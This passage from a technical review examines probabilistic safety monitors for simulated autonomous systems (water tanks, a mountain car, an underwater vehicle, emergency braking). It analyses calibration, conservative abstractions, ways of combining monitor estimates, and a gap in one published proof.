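Allikivi and colleagues then let the car choose its risk level from each estimate and calculated the expected outcome from the true probability. For each fitted curve they recorded the 1st percentile, the outcome that only 1% of positions fell below. In the results they plotted, this percentile was never negative for their own methods with the adjustments. Isotonic bins with Clopper-Pearson bounds did worse on this measure than logistic calibration, even though far fewer of the bins' estimates were too high. They suggest that the few errors in the bins were very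 large, which fits the speed choice, where the size of an overestimate matters as much as how often it occurs.

Without the cap, the authors' more cautious methods had a lower mean outcome than the two binned methods with Clopper-Pearson bounds, because taking a bigger risk sometimes led to a better outcome. The standard methods had higher averages on some curves and extremely low averages on others. With the cap, all the methods had quite similar averages. The cap also greatly improved the 1st percentile for the standard methods, so a large part of the benefit came from refusing to output probabilities higher than 2,000 cases can support. An engineer who cares mostly about the average could apply a cap to an ordinary calibrated estimate and get much of the protection with little loss.

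Every true curve in the synthetic data was built to rise with the score, which favours the method. The experiment therefore couldn't test what happens when the scores are in the wrong order. A camera program might give its highest scores to images washed out by glare, in which it can't detect an obstacle. Suppose such an image has a true probability of 0.95 and the 1,999 cases just below it have a probability of 0.999. The window will typically contain about two failures, and the method will then output about 0.996. With l = 2, a car that uses this estimate will choose a risk level about 13 times too high.

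## A monitor for water tanks, built from a cautious model

The window method uses held-out cases to make its estimates cautious. An engineer who knows how a system works can instead build a simplified model of it, called an abstraction, and calculate the worst outcome the model allows. Cleaveland and colleagues did this in 2023 for two simulated water tanks.

Each tank holds 100 units of water and loses 4.3 units at every time step. A single source can add 13.5 units per step to one tank at a time. A tank requests water when its level falls below 10 and stops requesting it above 90. If both tanks request water, the source fills the emptier one. The sensors are noisy and occasionally read "empty" or "full" regardless of the true level. These errors can quickly cause an overflow, because one more step of filling takes a tank from 91 to 100.2.

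A Bayesian filter combines the readings with the known inflow and outflow to give each possible water level a probability. It then sends the average level to the controller. The monitor has to estimate the probability that neither tank will run dry or overflow in the next ten steps.

### Turning the tanks into a table

Cleaveland and colleagues divide the water levels into boxes one unit wide. The abstraction allows a move from one box to another if any level in the first could lead to any level in the second. For example, a tank that holds between 50 and 51 units and has no inflow will hold between 45.7 and 46.7 units after one step. That range overlaps two boxes, so the abstraction allows a move to either, although in the real tank the exact starting level determines which.

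The model therefore has two kinds of uncertainty. Sensing errors are random, and the researchers estimate their probabilities from simulations. The moves between boxes are open choices with no probabilities. A scheduler is a rule that settles every open choice, and a program called a model checker finds the lowest probability of safety across all schedulers.

One way to find it is to work backwards. With no steps left, the probability is 1 in a safe box and 0 in an unsafe one. With k steps left, it is

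V_k(s) = min over choices a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_(k−1)(s′),

where s is the current box and the sum runs over the possible next boxes s′. The real tank's moves correspond to one way of settling the choices. The minimum therefore can't exceed the real probability of safety, provided that the random part of the model is right.

The model's caution accumulates over time. A real tank that drains for ten steps loses 43 units, so if it starts in the box 50–51, it still holds at least 7. In the model's worst case, the level drops five boxes per step and ends in the box 0–1, which counts as unsafe because it contains the level 0. Narrower boxes would usually reduce this exaggeration, but there would be more of them to check.

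The search also has to cover every scheduler. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs less computation. It tries a random sample of schedulers and keeps the lowest probability it finds. That probability can't be below the true minimum but may be well above it, so any error makes the system look safer than it is.

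The full search covered 51,005 initial states, one for each combination of the 101 levels in each tank and the five possible control settings. It took about 24 hours with 50 copies of the model checker running in parallel. The researchers stored the results in a table, so the running monitor only has to look them up.

### Using the table when the state is uncertain

The simplest monitor, the point-estimate monitor, looks up the table entry for the filter's average water level and ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. Suppose the filter assigns probability 0.9 to level 80, where the table entry is 1, and 0.1 to level 97, where the entry is 0.3. The average level is 81.7, so the monitor outputs about 1.

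The second monitor averages the table entries instead of the levels. If π(s) is the filter's probability for state s and G(s) is the table entry, its output is

M = Σ π(s) × G(s).

In the example, M is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. Cleaveland and colleagues prove their theorem for this state-distribution monitor only. They make three assumptions:

- The abstraction is conservative. If q(s) is the true probability of staying safe from state s, then G(s) ≤ q(s) for every s.
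- The filter is calibrated. When it gives a state the probability p, the system is in that state with frequency p.
- Once we know the true state, the monitor's output tells us nothing more about whether the system will stay safe.

Under these assumptions, the theorem states that the monitor is conservative. With the control command held fixed and X standing for the true state, the proof runs as follows:

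P(safe | M = p)
= Σ P(safe | X = s, M = p) × P(X = s | M = p)
= Σ q(s) × π(s)
≥ Σ G(s) × π(s)
= p.

The first equality splits the cases by true state. The second uses the independence assumption to replace the first factor with q(s), and calibration to replace the second factor with π(s). The inequality holds because the abstraction is conservative, and the last line is the definition of M.

### A gap in the second step

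The calibration assumption is not enough to justify the second step. It applies to cases where the filter gives a particular state a given probability, but the proof considers cases where the monitor produces a given output, and many different distributions can lead to the same output.

An example from *Evaluating model calibration in classification* shows that this matters. Its three classes can represent three states of a tank: "middle", where the tank always stays safe; "nearly full", where it always fails; and "low", where it stays safe half the time. The table gives the exact probabilities of safety for these states, which are 1, 0 and 0.5. The filter outputs each of six distributions equally often.

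| Filter's probabilities (middle, nearly full, low) | True frequencies | Monitor's output | True frequency of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.7, 0, 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

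Each state's probability is calibrated individually. For instance, the filter gives "middle" a probability of 0.1 in the first two rows, where the true frequencies of 0.2 and 0 average 0.1. The theorem is false as stated, because all three of its assumptions hold but three of the six outputs overstate safety by 0.1.

A stronger calibration condition repairs the proof. Suppose that whenever the filter outputs a whole distribution π, the true state follows π. Then P(X = s | M = p) equals the average of π(s) over all cases where M = p. The rest of the proof works with that average in place of π(s), because the average of M over those cases is p.

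A correct Bayesian filter meets the stronger condition. It outputs the true distribution of the state given the readings so far, and *Evaluating model calibration in classification* proves that any predictor that does this is calibrated as a whole distribution. The gap probably did little harm with the tanks, because the filter had the right dynamics and the sensor noise had a known variance. It is more worrying if a neural network estimates the state, since developers usually check such networks one class at a time, or only for the most likely class. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that this could matter in safety-critical uses, where an unlikely outcome may have severe consequences.

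Testing the stronger condition directly is impractical with many states. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) prove in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* that even telling a perfectly calibrated predictor from a badly calibrated one takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of classes. But the theorem still holds if, among the cases with output p, the table entry for the true state averages at least p. An engineer can check this weaker condition with a reliability diagram in a simulation, where the true state is known. The check would expose the problem in the second row of the example, where the average entry is 0.15 and the output is 0.25.

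Cleaveland and colleagues instead report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.00656 for their filter across all water levels, which they call negligible. If that figure averages over all 101 levels of a tank, it is less reassuring than it looks. Only one of those levels is correct at any time, so a useless filter that gave every level probability 0 would have an ECE of only 0.0099.

### When the filter's error persists

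The independence assumption is doubtful for a different reason. The controller acts on the filter's estimate, so the filter's errors affect what happens next. Suppose a tank is at 88 and filling, but the filter's estimate is 60. The monitor's output will be high, and the controller will keep filling until the tank overflows, unless better readings arrive in time. Among all cases with a true level of 88, those with the highest outputs may be the most dangerous, but the proof uses the same q(s) for all of them.

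Cleaveland and colleagues suggest something similar. The state-distribution monitor distinguished safe cases from unsafe ones about as well as a monitor that was given the true state. They suspect that the filter's distribution contains information about how well the filter will perform in the near future. If so, the output provides information beyond the true state, and the third assumption fails.

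### Why the abstraction may not be conservative

The boxes make the model cautious about how water moves, but not about sensing errors. Cleaveland and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 50 steps, recorded the gap between the filter's estimate and the true level, and used the histogram of those gaps as the model's error probabilities. The histogram describes average behaviour, and chance can make a dangerous error look rarer than it is. The researchers expect the model to be conservative on average because it treats the water cautiously, but say they can't prove it.

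An engineer can't simply shift the error probabilities in the safe direction, because it is often unclear which direction is safe. Overestimating the water level delays filling, which is dangerous when the tank is nearly empty but protective when it is nearly full.

The model also does not account for earlier sensing errors, whereas a filter's errors affect its later estimates. Suppose that 5% of estimates are badly wrong and that two bad ones in a row cause an overflow. If the errors are independent, the chance that two consecutive estimates are both bad is 0.25%. If half of all bad estimates lead to another, it is 2.5%, and a model fitted only to the overall error rate would understate the danger tenfold. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, later built models of perception that are provably conservative with high probability.

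### The 2023 experiment

To test the monitors, Cleaveland and colleagues ran 500 trials of 50 steps, with starting water levels between 40 and 60. In 74 trials a tank ran dry or overflowed. In one of these, a tank overflowed at step 42. The monitors' estimates had begun to drop around step 30, about as early as a ten-step forecast allows.

They compared the two monitors with a third that used the true state, which is available only in simulation. The expected conservative calibration error (ECCE) measures only the overconfident part of the expected calibration error (ECE).

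| Monitor | ECE | ECCE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.0157 | 0.00818 | 0.0292 | 0.828 |
| State distribution | 0.00252 | 0.000899 | 0.0275 | 0.867 |
| True state | 0.0129 | 0.00459 | 0.0273 | 0.870 |

The state-distribution monitor has by far the lowest ECE and ECCE, so averaging over the filter's uncertainty clearly helped. Because failures were rare, the small errors in the table are weak evidence that the monitors were useful. If the monitors gave an estimate at every step, there were up to 25,000 estimates, of which only about 740 came within ten steps of a failure. A monitor that always output 1 would then have an ECCE of about 0.03, and one that always output 0.97 would have a Brier score of about 0.029, close to the three in the table. The AUC is better evidence, since a constant output would have an AUC of 0.5.

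It is puzzling that the point-estimate monitor has the highest ECCE of the three. Cleaveland and colleagues say that it and the true-state monitor were conservative in every bin of their reliability diagrams, which would give both an ECCE of zero.

The diagrams omit bins with fewer than 50 estimates, so there could be overconfident cases in them. But those bins are probably too small to explain the result. With 25,000 estimates, an ECCE of 0.00818 means about 205 more unsafe cases than the estimates implied. A bin of 49 estimates that average 0.85 can contribute at most 42 of these, and bins with lower estimates contribute less. At least seven of the ten bins would have to be missing from the diagram, with almost every case in them unsafe. Even if only 19,000 estimates counted, five such bins would have to be missing.

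A likelier explanation is the way the diagrams show the top bin, which covers estimates from 0.9 to 1. Its bar looks conservative if it rises above 0.95, the height of the diagonal in the middle of the bin. The ECCE uses the average estimate in the bin. If that average is 0.99 and the system stays safe 98.1% of the time, the bar looks conservative even though failures are almost twice as common as the estimates imply. If 90% of all estimates were in that bin, this gap alone would produce an ECCE of about 0.008.

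The table also shows that the point-estimate monitor wasn't conservative on these trials. Its overconfident bins contribute 0.0082 to its ECE, which is its ECCE, and its underconfident bins contribute the remaining 0.0075. Its average estimate was therefore slightly above the observed frequency of safety, which is impossible for a conservative monitor.

### What 500 trials can show

Some of this overconfidence could be due to chance. The 25,000 estimates aren't independent, because a single failure makes about ten of them wrong together. If someone repeated the 500 trials, the number of failures would typically change by about eight, which would change the number of unsafe estimates by about 80 and the ECCE by about 0.003. The true-state monitor's ECCE of 0.0046 could easily be due to chance. The point-estimate monitor's 0.0082 is harder to attribute to chance, especially since the state-distribution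 monitor did so much better in the same experiment.

Cleaveland and colleagues treat the true-state monitor as a test of the abstraction, since its estimates come straight from the table with no sensing error. They call its slightly underconfident bins and low ECCE "strong evidence" that the abstraction is conservative, but this overstates the evidence. The theorem requires every table entry to be at or below the true probability, but each bin pools many states, so entries that are too low can offset others that are too high. The trials also started with both tanks about half full, so they probably never reached many of the 51,005 states in the table.

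A better test would start many runs from the same state and compare the share that stay safe with the table entry for that state. Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues did this in their 2021 paper for a simulated car that brakes for an obstacle. They ran it 300 times from one starting distance and speed, and it crashed 20 times, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 10% for the chance of a collision. High table entries need many more runs. An estimate of 0.999 requires roughly 4,600 runs without a failure, and testing every entry with that many would take up to 235 million runs of ten steps each. That may be practical for two simulated tanks but not for real ones.

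## A mountain car and an underwater vehicle, with several monitors combined

In 2022, Ruchkin and colleagues presented a framework in which they prove in advance that a system will stay safe if certain assumptions hold. While the system runs, a separate monitor for each assumption estimates the probability that the assumption holds, and a formula combines these estimates into one probability of safety. Unlike the water tank monitor, this framework needs no table of states.

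Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe the assumptions for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles:

- The vehicle's state is one for which the proof succeeded.
- The vehicle responds to commands as the model predicts.
- The measured distance to an obstacle is accurate to within a stated bound.
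- The measured distance and heading to the pipeline are accurate to within a stated bound.
- The detector never misses an obstacle.
- The detector never reports an obstacle that isn't there.

Requiring all six assumptions at once would make the estimate lower than necessary. When the detector reports no obstacle, there can be no false alarm and the accuracy of the obstacle distance doesn't matter, but the detector may have missed an obstacle. When it reports one, a false alarm is possible and the distance matters, but a missed obstacle is not a concern. The engineers therefore write a logical formula that selects the relevant assumptions in each situation. This formula is easy to get wrong, and the one printed in the paper swaps the last two assumptions, as the paper's own explanation shows. A monitor built from it would leave out missed obstacles exactly when the detector reports nothing,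 so its estimate could stay high as the vehicle approached a rock.

### Why the proof makes the estimate cautious

The proof uses reachability analysis, which computes a region certain to contain every state the model could reach. Ruchkin and colleagues divide the possible starting states and noise levels into small boxes and analyse each box separately. The proof succeeds for a box if the region computed for it contains no unsafe state. The assumptions are then that the real system started in a box for which the proof succeeded and that it behaves like the model.

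If the assumptions guarantee safety, then among all cases with the combined estimate p, every case in which they hold is also a safe one. So

P(safe | estimate = p) ≥ P(assumptions hold | estimate = p).

If the estimate is conservative about the assumptions, the right-hand side is at least p, so the estimate is also conservative about safety. This is the idea behind Theorem 7 in the paper. The theorem also covers imperfect monitors, because the conservative calibration error (CCE), the largest overestimate at any output value, is never higher for safety than for the assumptions.

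Calibration needs more than this, because a system can stay safe even when an assumption fails. Suppose the combined estimate is 0.7 and the assumptions hold in 70% of the cases that receive this estimate. If 18% of the remaining cases are safe anyway, the frequency of safety is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.754. If 60% are safe anyway, it is 0.88. The estimate is conservative in both examples, but it is too low by 0.054 in the first and 0.18 in the second. Theorem 6, which bounds the expected calibration error (ECE) for safety, therefore also requires that violated assumptions usually lead to failure.

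An engineer could satisfy Theorem 7 with very narrow assumptions, such as sensors with no noise at all. A real system would violate that assumption all the time, so a good monitor would output almost 0 in every run, which is conservative but useless. Broader assumptions cover more of the safe runs but make the proof harder, so Ruchkin and colleagues started with simple models and extended them as long as the proofs succeeded.

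Theorem 7 also requires a complete list of assumptions. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime monitoring, and found that papers often leave assumptions about sensing vague and rarely state those about neural networks. If the proof depends on an unstated assumption, nobody builds a monitor for it, and the combined estimate can be too high even if every existing monitor is perfect.

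The 2021 paper lists prediction as an open question, because its monitors estimate only whether the assumptions have held so far. A proof about the next 30 seconds also needs them to hold for those 30 seconds. If a fin jams after the monitor gives its estimate, the vehicle may fail even if the estimate was correct when it was made.

### Multiplying the estimates

Suppose safety needs two assumptions, A1 and A2, and their monitors output the estimates M1 and M2. The simplest rule is to multiply the estimates, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Ruchkin and colleagues prove an upper limit on the CCE of this product, but the limit is 0.25 even when both monitors are perfectly calibrated.

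A crude argument gives the same number. If the product is x, neither estimate can be below x. Each assumption then holds with probability at least x, and if the two are independent, both hold with probability at least x². The difference x − x² is largest at x = 0.5, where it is 0.25. But this leaves out that when one estimate is close to x, the other must be close to 1.

Using that fact gives a much better result. Consider all the cases in which the product is x, for some x above 0, and make two assumptions about independence. Once we know a monitor's output, the other monitor's output tells us nothing more about its assumption. And among cases with the same product, whether one assumption holds tells us nothing about the other. Since M2 = x / M1,

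P(A1 and A2 | x)
= P(A1 | x) × P(A2 | x)
= E[M1 | x] × E[M2 | x]
= x × E[M1 | x] × E[1/M1 | x]
≥ x.

The last step holds because the average of a positive quantity times the average of its reciprocal is never below 1. The product is therefore conservative. For example, suppose the two monitors output 0.8 and 0.6 in half the cases and 0.6 and 0.8 in the other half. The product is always 0.48, each assumption holds in 70% of cases, and both hold in 49%. If the monitors are conservative rather than calibrated, each assumption is at least as likely as its monitor estimates, so the result still holds.

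One could instead assume that A1 and A2 are independent for each pair of outputs. The probability that both hold is then M1 × M2 = x, which makes the product exactly calibrated.

If the assumptions aren't independent, the product can be too high by 0.25. Suppose each assumption holds half the time but they never hold together. Two calibrated monitors that always output 0.5 give a product of 0.25, but the true frequency of both holding is 0. Dependence is dangerous when one assumption tends to fail while the other holds. If murky water makes both fail together, the product is conservative. For example, with two estimates of 0.9 and failures that always coincide, both assumptions hold 90% of the time, but the product is 0.81.

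Dependence between the assumptions matters less when both estimates are high. If each monitor's estimate for its own assumption is correct for every pair of outputs, the probability that both assumptions hold is at least M1 + M2 − 1. The product M1 × M2 exceeds this bound by (1 − M1) × (1 − M2), which is 0.01 when both estimates are 0.9. An engineer who doubts that the assumptions are independent can use the bound as the estimate instead.

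Errors in the monitors are more serious because they accumulate. Suppose the assumptions are independent. If both monitors output 0.9 where the true probability is 0.8, the product is 0.81, but the true joint probability is 0.64. With ten assumptions, outputs of 0.99 where the true probability is 0.98 give a product of 0.90, but the true joint probability is 0.82.

### Averaging them

Ruchkin and colleagues also tested a weighted average of the estimates. They proved a limit on its ECE but not on its CCE, for which no useful limit is possible. Two assumptions can't both hold more often than the less likely one does, and an average is never below the smaller estimate, so even with perfect monitors the average is at or above the true probability that both assumptions hold. If one monitor correctly outputs 1 and the other correctly outputs 0, an equally weighted average is 0.5, but the true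 probability is 0. The overestimate approaches 1 as more weight moves to the monitor that outputs 1.

The average would be conservative if safety needed only one of the two assumptions to hold, because the probability that at least one holds is no lower than the probability of the likelier one. The combination rule therefore has to match the logical formula.

Two other rules learn from data that includes both monitors' outputs and whether the assumptions held. Logistic regression fits a weighted formula to the outputs, and a Bayesian rule estimates the same relationship from histograms. Multiplication needs no such joint data, so teams can build and calibrate their monitors independently. The paper also reports results for squaring the product, which lowers every estimate except 0 and 1.

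### Weighting overconfidence when fitting a monitor

Before combining the monitors, Ruchkin and colleagues recalibrated each one by Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers to known outcomes. To make a monitor more cautious, they gave overconfidence a weight of λ in the loss that the fit minimises. A λ of 0.5 counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally, while 0.8 counts overconfidence four times as much.

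Suppose an assumption holds in a share q of the cases with a given raw score. For both the squared and the logarithmic loss, the estimate that minimises the weighted loss is

p = (1 − λ)q / ((1 − λ)q + λ(1 − q)).

With λ = 0.5, the formula gives q. With λ = 0.8, it divides the odds by four. This lowers 0.5 to 0.20 and 0.9 to 0.69, but it lowers 0.99 only to 0.96 and 0.999 only to 0.996. Unlike a flat deduction, the formula lets a monitor output high estimates when they are justified, but it leaves little margin for error in those estimates. A curve with only two adjustable numbers usually can't reach the best value at every score, so a refit that lowers most estimates may raise some of them.

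### The two simulated systems

The mountain car is a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb out. Here "safe" means the car reaches the top within 110 steps. A neural network controls the car using noisy readings of its position and speed. The hill has one of two slopes, and the proof covers only the gentler one.

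One monitor, here called the state monitor, estimates whether the car's starting position and sensor noise fall in the range for which the proof succeeded. It samples many combinations of these values and gives more weight to those that fit the readings so far. Its output is the share of the weight in the proven range. The model monitor tests whether the last six readings fit the model with the gentler hill. The researchers ran the car 2,002 times and collected 196,449 estimates.

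The second system is the pipeline vehicle, without obstacles, in a detailed simulator. It counts as safe if it stays between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds, because its sonar works only in that range. The vehicle starts 12 to 22 metres away, heading towards the pipe, and has to turn sharply. In a third of runs a fin gets stuck, which limits how sharply it can turn. The state monitor tracks the vehicle's distance and heading, while the model monitor uses the last four readings. The test had 194 runs, with 20 estimates from each.

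For each system, the researchers fitted the monitors on a random half of the data and tested them on the other half. They repeated this 20 times and reported the averages.

A monitor can be conservative about its own assumption and still overestimate safety when another assumption has no monitor. With λ = 0.8, the car's state monitor had a CCE of −0.002 for its own assumption, which is conservative. As an estimate of safety, its CCE was 0.465, because its assumption does not rule out the steeper hill.

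Combining the monitors raised the AUC, the chance that a safe case gets a higher estimate than an unsafe one. For the car, the AUC was 0.70 and 0.67 for the two monitors alone and 0.78 for their product. For the underwater vehicle, it was 0.80 and 0.66 alone and 0.82 for the product. The Bayesian rule reached 0.92 for the vehicle, but it also overestimated safety by up to 0.22, and its CCE for the car was 0.57. Its probabilities were therefore not safe to rely on, even though it ranked cases well.

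### What the vehicle gained and lost

The table gives the vehicle's results for predicting safety. In each pair, the left number is for the neutral setting, λ = 0.5, and the right number is for λ = 0.8.

| Rule for the vehicle | CCE | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.184 → −0.080 | 0.107 → 0.310 | 0.182 → 0.277 |
| Squared product | −0.044 → −0.164 | 0.239 → 0.466 | 0.235 → 0.415 |
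| Weighted average | 0.417 → 0.051 | 0.188 → 0.120 | 0.227 → 0.186 |
| Logistic regression | 0.143 → −0.048 | 0.079 → 0.258 | 0.173 → 0.243 |

The cautious setting made the product conservative but nearly tripled its ECE, to 0.31. A conservative monitor's ECE is the overall frequency of safety minus the average estimate, so the tuned product's estimates were on average 0.31 too low.

A CCE of −0.08 also means that no estimate can be above 0.92, because each estimate is at least 0.08 below the frequency of safety, which can't exceed 1. An operator with a threshold of 0.95 would stop the vehicle every time.

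The tuned product has a Brier score of 0.277, which is worse than the 0.25 a monitor would score by always outputting 0.5. Its AUC hardly changed, falling from 0.821 to 0.818, so it still ranks safe cases above unsafe ones about as well as before, but its probabilities are too low to use at face value. An operator who chooses a threshold from past runs would do almost as well as before, but one who calculates it from the losses of stopping and failing would stop far too often.

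The neutral squared product is also conservative, and it worsens ECE and Brier score less than the tuned product does. Its scores on both are about the same as those of the tuned logistic regression, and it needs no joint data. Surprisingly, the weighted average offered a good compromise on these runs despite having no theoretical guarantee, though it remained slightly overconfident. Its estimates started far too high, so lowering them improved all three measures and left it with a CCE of only 0.051 and by far the lowest ECE at the cautious setting.

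These figures are imprecise. Each test used about 97 runs, and the neutral product's CCE had a standard deviation of 0.12 across the 20 splits. The splits reuse the same 194 runs, so the results would probably vary more with new runs. The change from 0.184 to −0.080 is large enough to take seriously, but the smaller differences between rules may be due to chance.

### What the car gained and lost

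| Rule for the car | CCE | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.180 → 0.176 | 0.129 → 0.223 | 0.202 → 0.242 |
| Squared product | 0.175 → 0.169 | 0.213 → 0.273 | 0.234 → 0.276 |
| Weighted average | 0.467 → 0.228 | 0.223 → 0.172 | 0.244 → 0.220 |
| Logistic regression | −0.018 → −0.237 | 0.129 → 0.276 | 0.212 → 0.275 |

For the car, the cautious setting made the product's estimates less accurate, raising ECE by 0.094. It barely changed the worst overestimate, as CCE fell by 0.004, less than the standard deviation between splits.

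Subtracting 0.18 from every neutral estimate would have worked better than the tuning. It would bring the measured CCE to about zero, removing the overconfidence that the tuning left. The drawback is that the ECE could rise substantially, to at most about 0.31.

Logistic regression was conservative for the car even at the neutral setting, because some runs stayed safe after an assumption had failed. When Ruchkin and colleagues tested the same rule as an estimate of whether the assumptions held, its CCE was 0.108, compared with −0.018 for safety. At the cautious setting it became far too pessimistic, with a CCE of −0.237. By the same reasoning as for the vehicle, its estimates could hardly have exceeded 0.76.

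The size of this effect can be calculated from the ECEs. If a monitor is conservative about both the assumptions and safety, each ECE is a frequency minus the same average estimate, so the difference between the two ECEs is the share of cases that were safe despite a violated assumption. For the car, the tuned logistic regression had an ECE of 0.144 for the assumptions and 0.276 for safety, so that share is about 13%. For the vehicle, the tuned product's ECEs give about 2%. The vehicle's assumptions therefore separated safe runs from unsafe ones more sharply. This agrees with the paper's finding that 18% of the car's runs with violated assumptions were safe, compared with 6% of the vehicle's.

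The results of both studies were consistent with Theorem 7. The average CCE was lower for safety than for the assumptions with every combining rule, in both systems and both settings. For the car, the product rule was overconfident about safety because it overestimated the probability that the assumptions held.

### Why the car stayed overconfident

Ruchkin and colleagues traced the problem to the car's model monitor. With λ = 0.8, its estimates became more conservative on average, but those of 0.9 and above became less conservative. A product of two probabilities can reach 0.9 only if both are at least 0.9, so the product's highest estimates depend entirely on the range in which the model monitor had become less conservative. An operator would let the car continue at those same high estimates.

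Dependence between the assumptions can't explain an overestimate of this size. When both monitors' estimates are at least 0.9 and each is correct for its own assumption, dependence adds at most 0.01 to the error. Squaring the product didn't help, because it lowers an estimate of 0.99 only to 0.98.

The model monitor's summary figures did not show that its highest estimates had got worse. Its CCE for its own assumption fell from 0.278 to 0.241. Because CCE measures the largest overestimate, the largest one at the neutral setting must have been at some lower estimate, where tuning reduced it.

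Even a reliability diagram can fail to show such a change if all estimates from 0.9 to 1 are in one bin. For example, the bin might hold 1,000 cases of two kinds.

| Cases | True frequency of safety | Estimate before tuning | Estimate after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Whole bin | 0.934 | 0.944 | 0.926 |

Tuning raises the largest overestimate in the bin from 0.01 to 0.04. Yet the bin appears to have become conservative, because its average estimate goes from 0.010 above the frequency of safety to 0.008 below it. An operator with a threshold of 0.95 continues only in the 200 cases with the higher estimates. Based on the tuned monitor's estimates, she expects 2 failures in those cases, but 10 occur.

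*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that, apart from sampling noise, binning can lower the measured calibration error but not raise it. The same is true of the CCE, because a bin's average gap can't exceed the largest gap inside it. The car's true CCE may therefore have been higher than the reported 0.176.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports a severe case of this in a neural network that classifies small photographs. In the bin for confidences from 0.9 to 1, the average confidence was within 0.022 of the share of correct answers. Yet only 50% of the answers with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.91 were correct, and fewer than 73% of those between 0.90 and 0.96. Most answers in the bin had a confidence above 0.98 and were nearly always correct, so the bin's averages hid the errors among the less confident answers.

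Ding and colleagues propose bins whose widths adapt to where the estimates lie. For a safety monitor, an engineer should at least place a bin boundary at the threshold for continuing, so that cases in which the system would stop can't offset errors in cases where it would continue. The car study, with about 1,000 test runs per split, had enough data to divide the top bin into a few parts, but the vehicle study, with 97 test runs, did not. About one of those 97 runs should fail if an estimate of 0.99 is right, and about three if the correct estimate is 0.97. Chance could easily account for that difference.

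Ruchkin and colleagues concluded that the field needed recalibration methods that are guaranteed to be conservative, and that monitors like theirs should be used as an early warning rather than as the final judgment of safety. The window method that Allikivi and colleagues published two years later has such a guarantee.

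## Emergency braking and other models learned from data

The water tank model used sensing-error probabilities as if they were exact, although they were estimated from only 100 simulations. If such an estimate is too optimistic, the calculated probability of safety can be too high, even if the rest of the model is conservative.

For example, suppose a camera program finds an obstacle in 95 of 100 test images. If every frame is an independent trial with a detection probability of 0.95, the program will miss the obstacle in three frames in a row with probability 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. But a program with a detection probability of only 0.90 has about a 6% chance of finding the obstacle in 95 or more of 100 images, and it will miss three in a row with probability 1 in 1,000. If the true probability were 0.90, an engineer who assumed 0.95 would underestimate the chance of three misses in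 a row by a factor of eight.

A Clopper-Pearson lower bound guards against overestimating the detection rate from a limited sample. For 95 detections in 100 images, the bound is 0.874 at 99% confidence. Using it instead of the observed rate of 0.95 lowers the estimated probability of detecting the obstacle within three frames from 0.9999 to 0.998, which leaves about a 1 in 500 chance of missing it in all three.

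### Intervals in a model of emergency braking

In 2025, Cleaveland and colleagues used such bounds in a model of automatic emergency braking. A car approaches a stationary obstacle and has to stop more than 5 metres away from it. At each time step, if a detector reports the obstacle, the controller uses the car's speed and distance from the obstacle to choose between no braking, light braking and maximum braking. If the detector misses the obstacle, the car doesn't brake during that step.

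The model divides the distance to the obstacle into boxes and gives each box an interval of possible detection probabilities. The model checker then finds the lowest probability of safety over everything the model leaves open, including the detection probabilities within their intervals. The engineer therefore doesn't have to know in advance whether a higher or a lower probability is more dangerous, which is obvious for the braking car but wasn't for the sensing errors of the water tanks.

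Each interval has to be wide enough to allow for two sources of error. One is the limited number of test images, which a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval covers. The other is that the detection probability changes within a box, because the detector works better at close range. If a box covers distances from 30 to 40 metres, the data may give a good estimate of the average over the box, but a car entering it at 40 metres has a lower chance than that of detecting the obstacle.

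To allow for this change, Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic regression, here a smooth S-shaped curve, to the detection results at all distances. They then extend each end of a box's interval by the curve's spread in that box, meaning its highest value minus its lowest. The true probability at any distance in the box differs from the box's average by at most the spread of the true probabilities there. So if the original interval contains the average and the curve's spread is at least as large as the true spread, the extended interval contains the true probability at every distance in the box.

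Widening the box reduces one of the two sources of error and increases the other. The table is for 1,000 test images spread evenly over 50 metres and a detector whose chance of success is 50% at 35 metres and follows the curve in the synthetic test below. It shows how far the interval extends on each side of 0.5 for a box centred at 35 metres, with 95% confidence for that box alone.

| Box width | Images in the box | Margin for limited data | Margin for change within the box | Total |
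|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 20 | 0.228 | 0.025 | 0.253 |
| 4 metres | 80 | 0.114 | 0.100 | 0.214 |
| 10 metres | 200 | 0.071 | 0.245 | 0.316 |

### What "conservative with high probability" guarantees

All the intervals have to be right at once. The chance that at least one is wrong can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, so if the acceptable chance of any error is α and there are n boxes, each interval may be wrong with probability at most α/n. With 20 boxes and 99% confidence overall, each box needs a confidence of 99.95%. The lower bound for 95 detections in 100 images then falls from 0.874 to 0.836.

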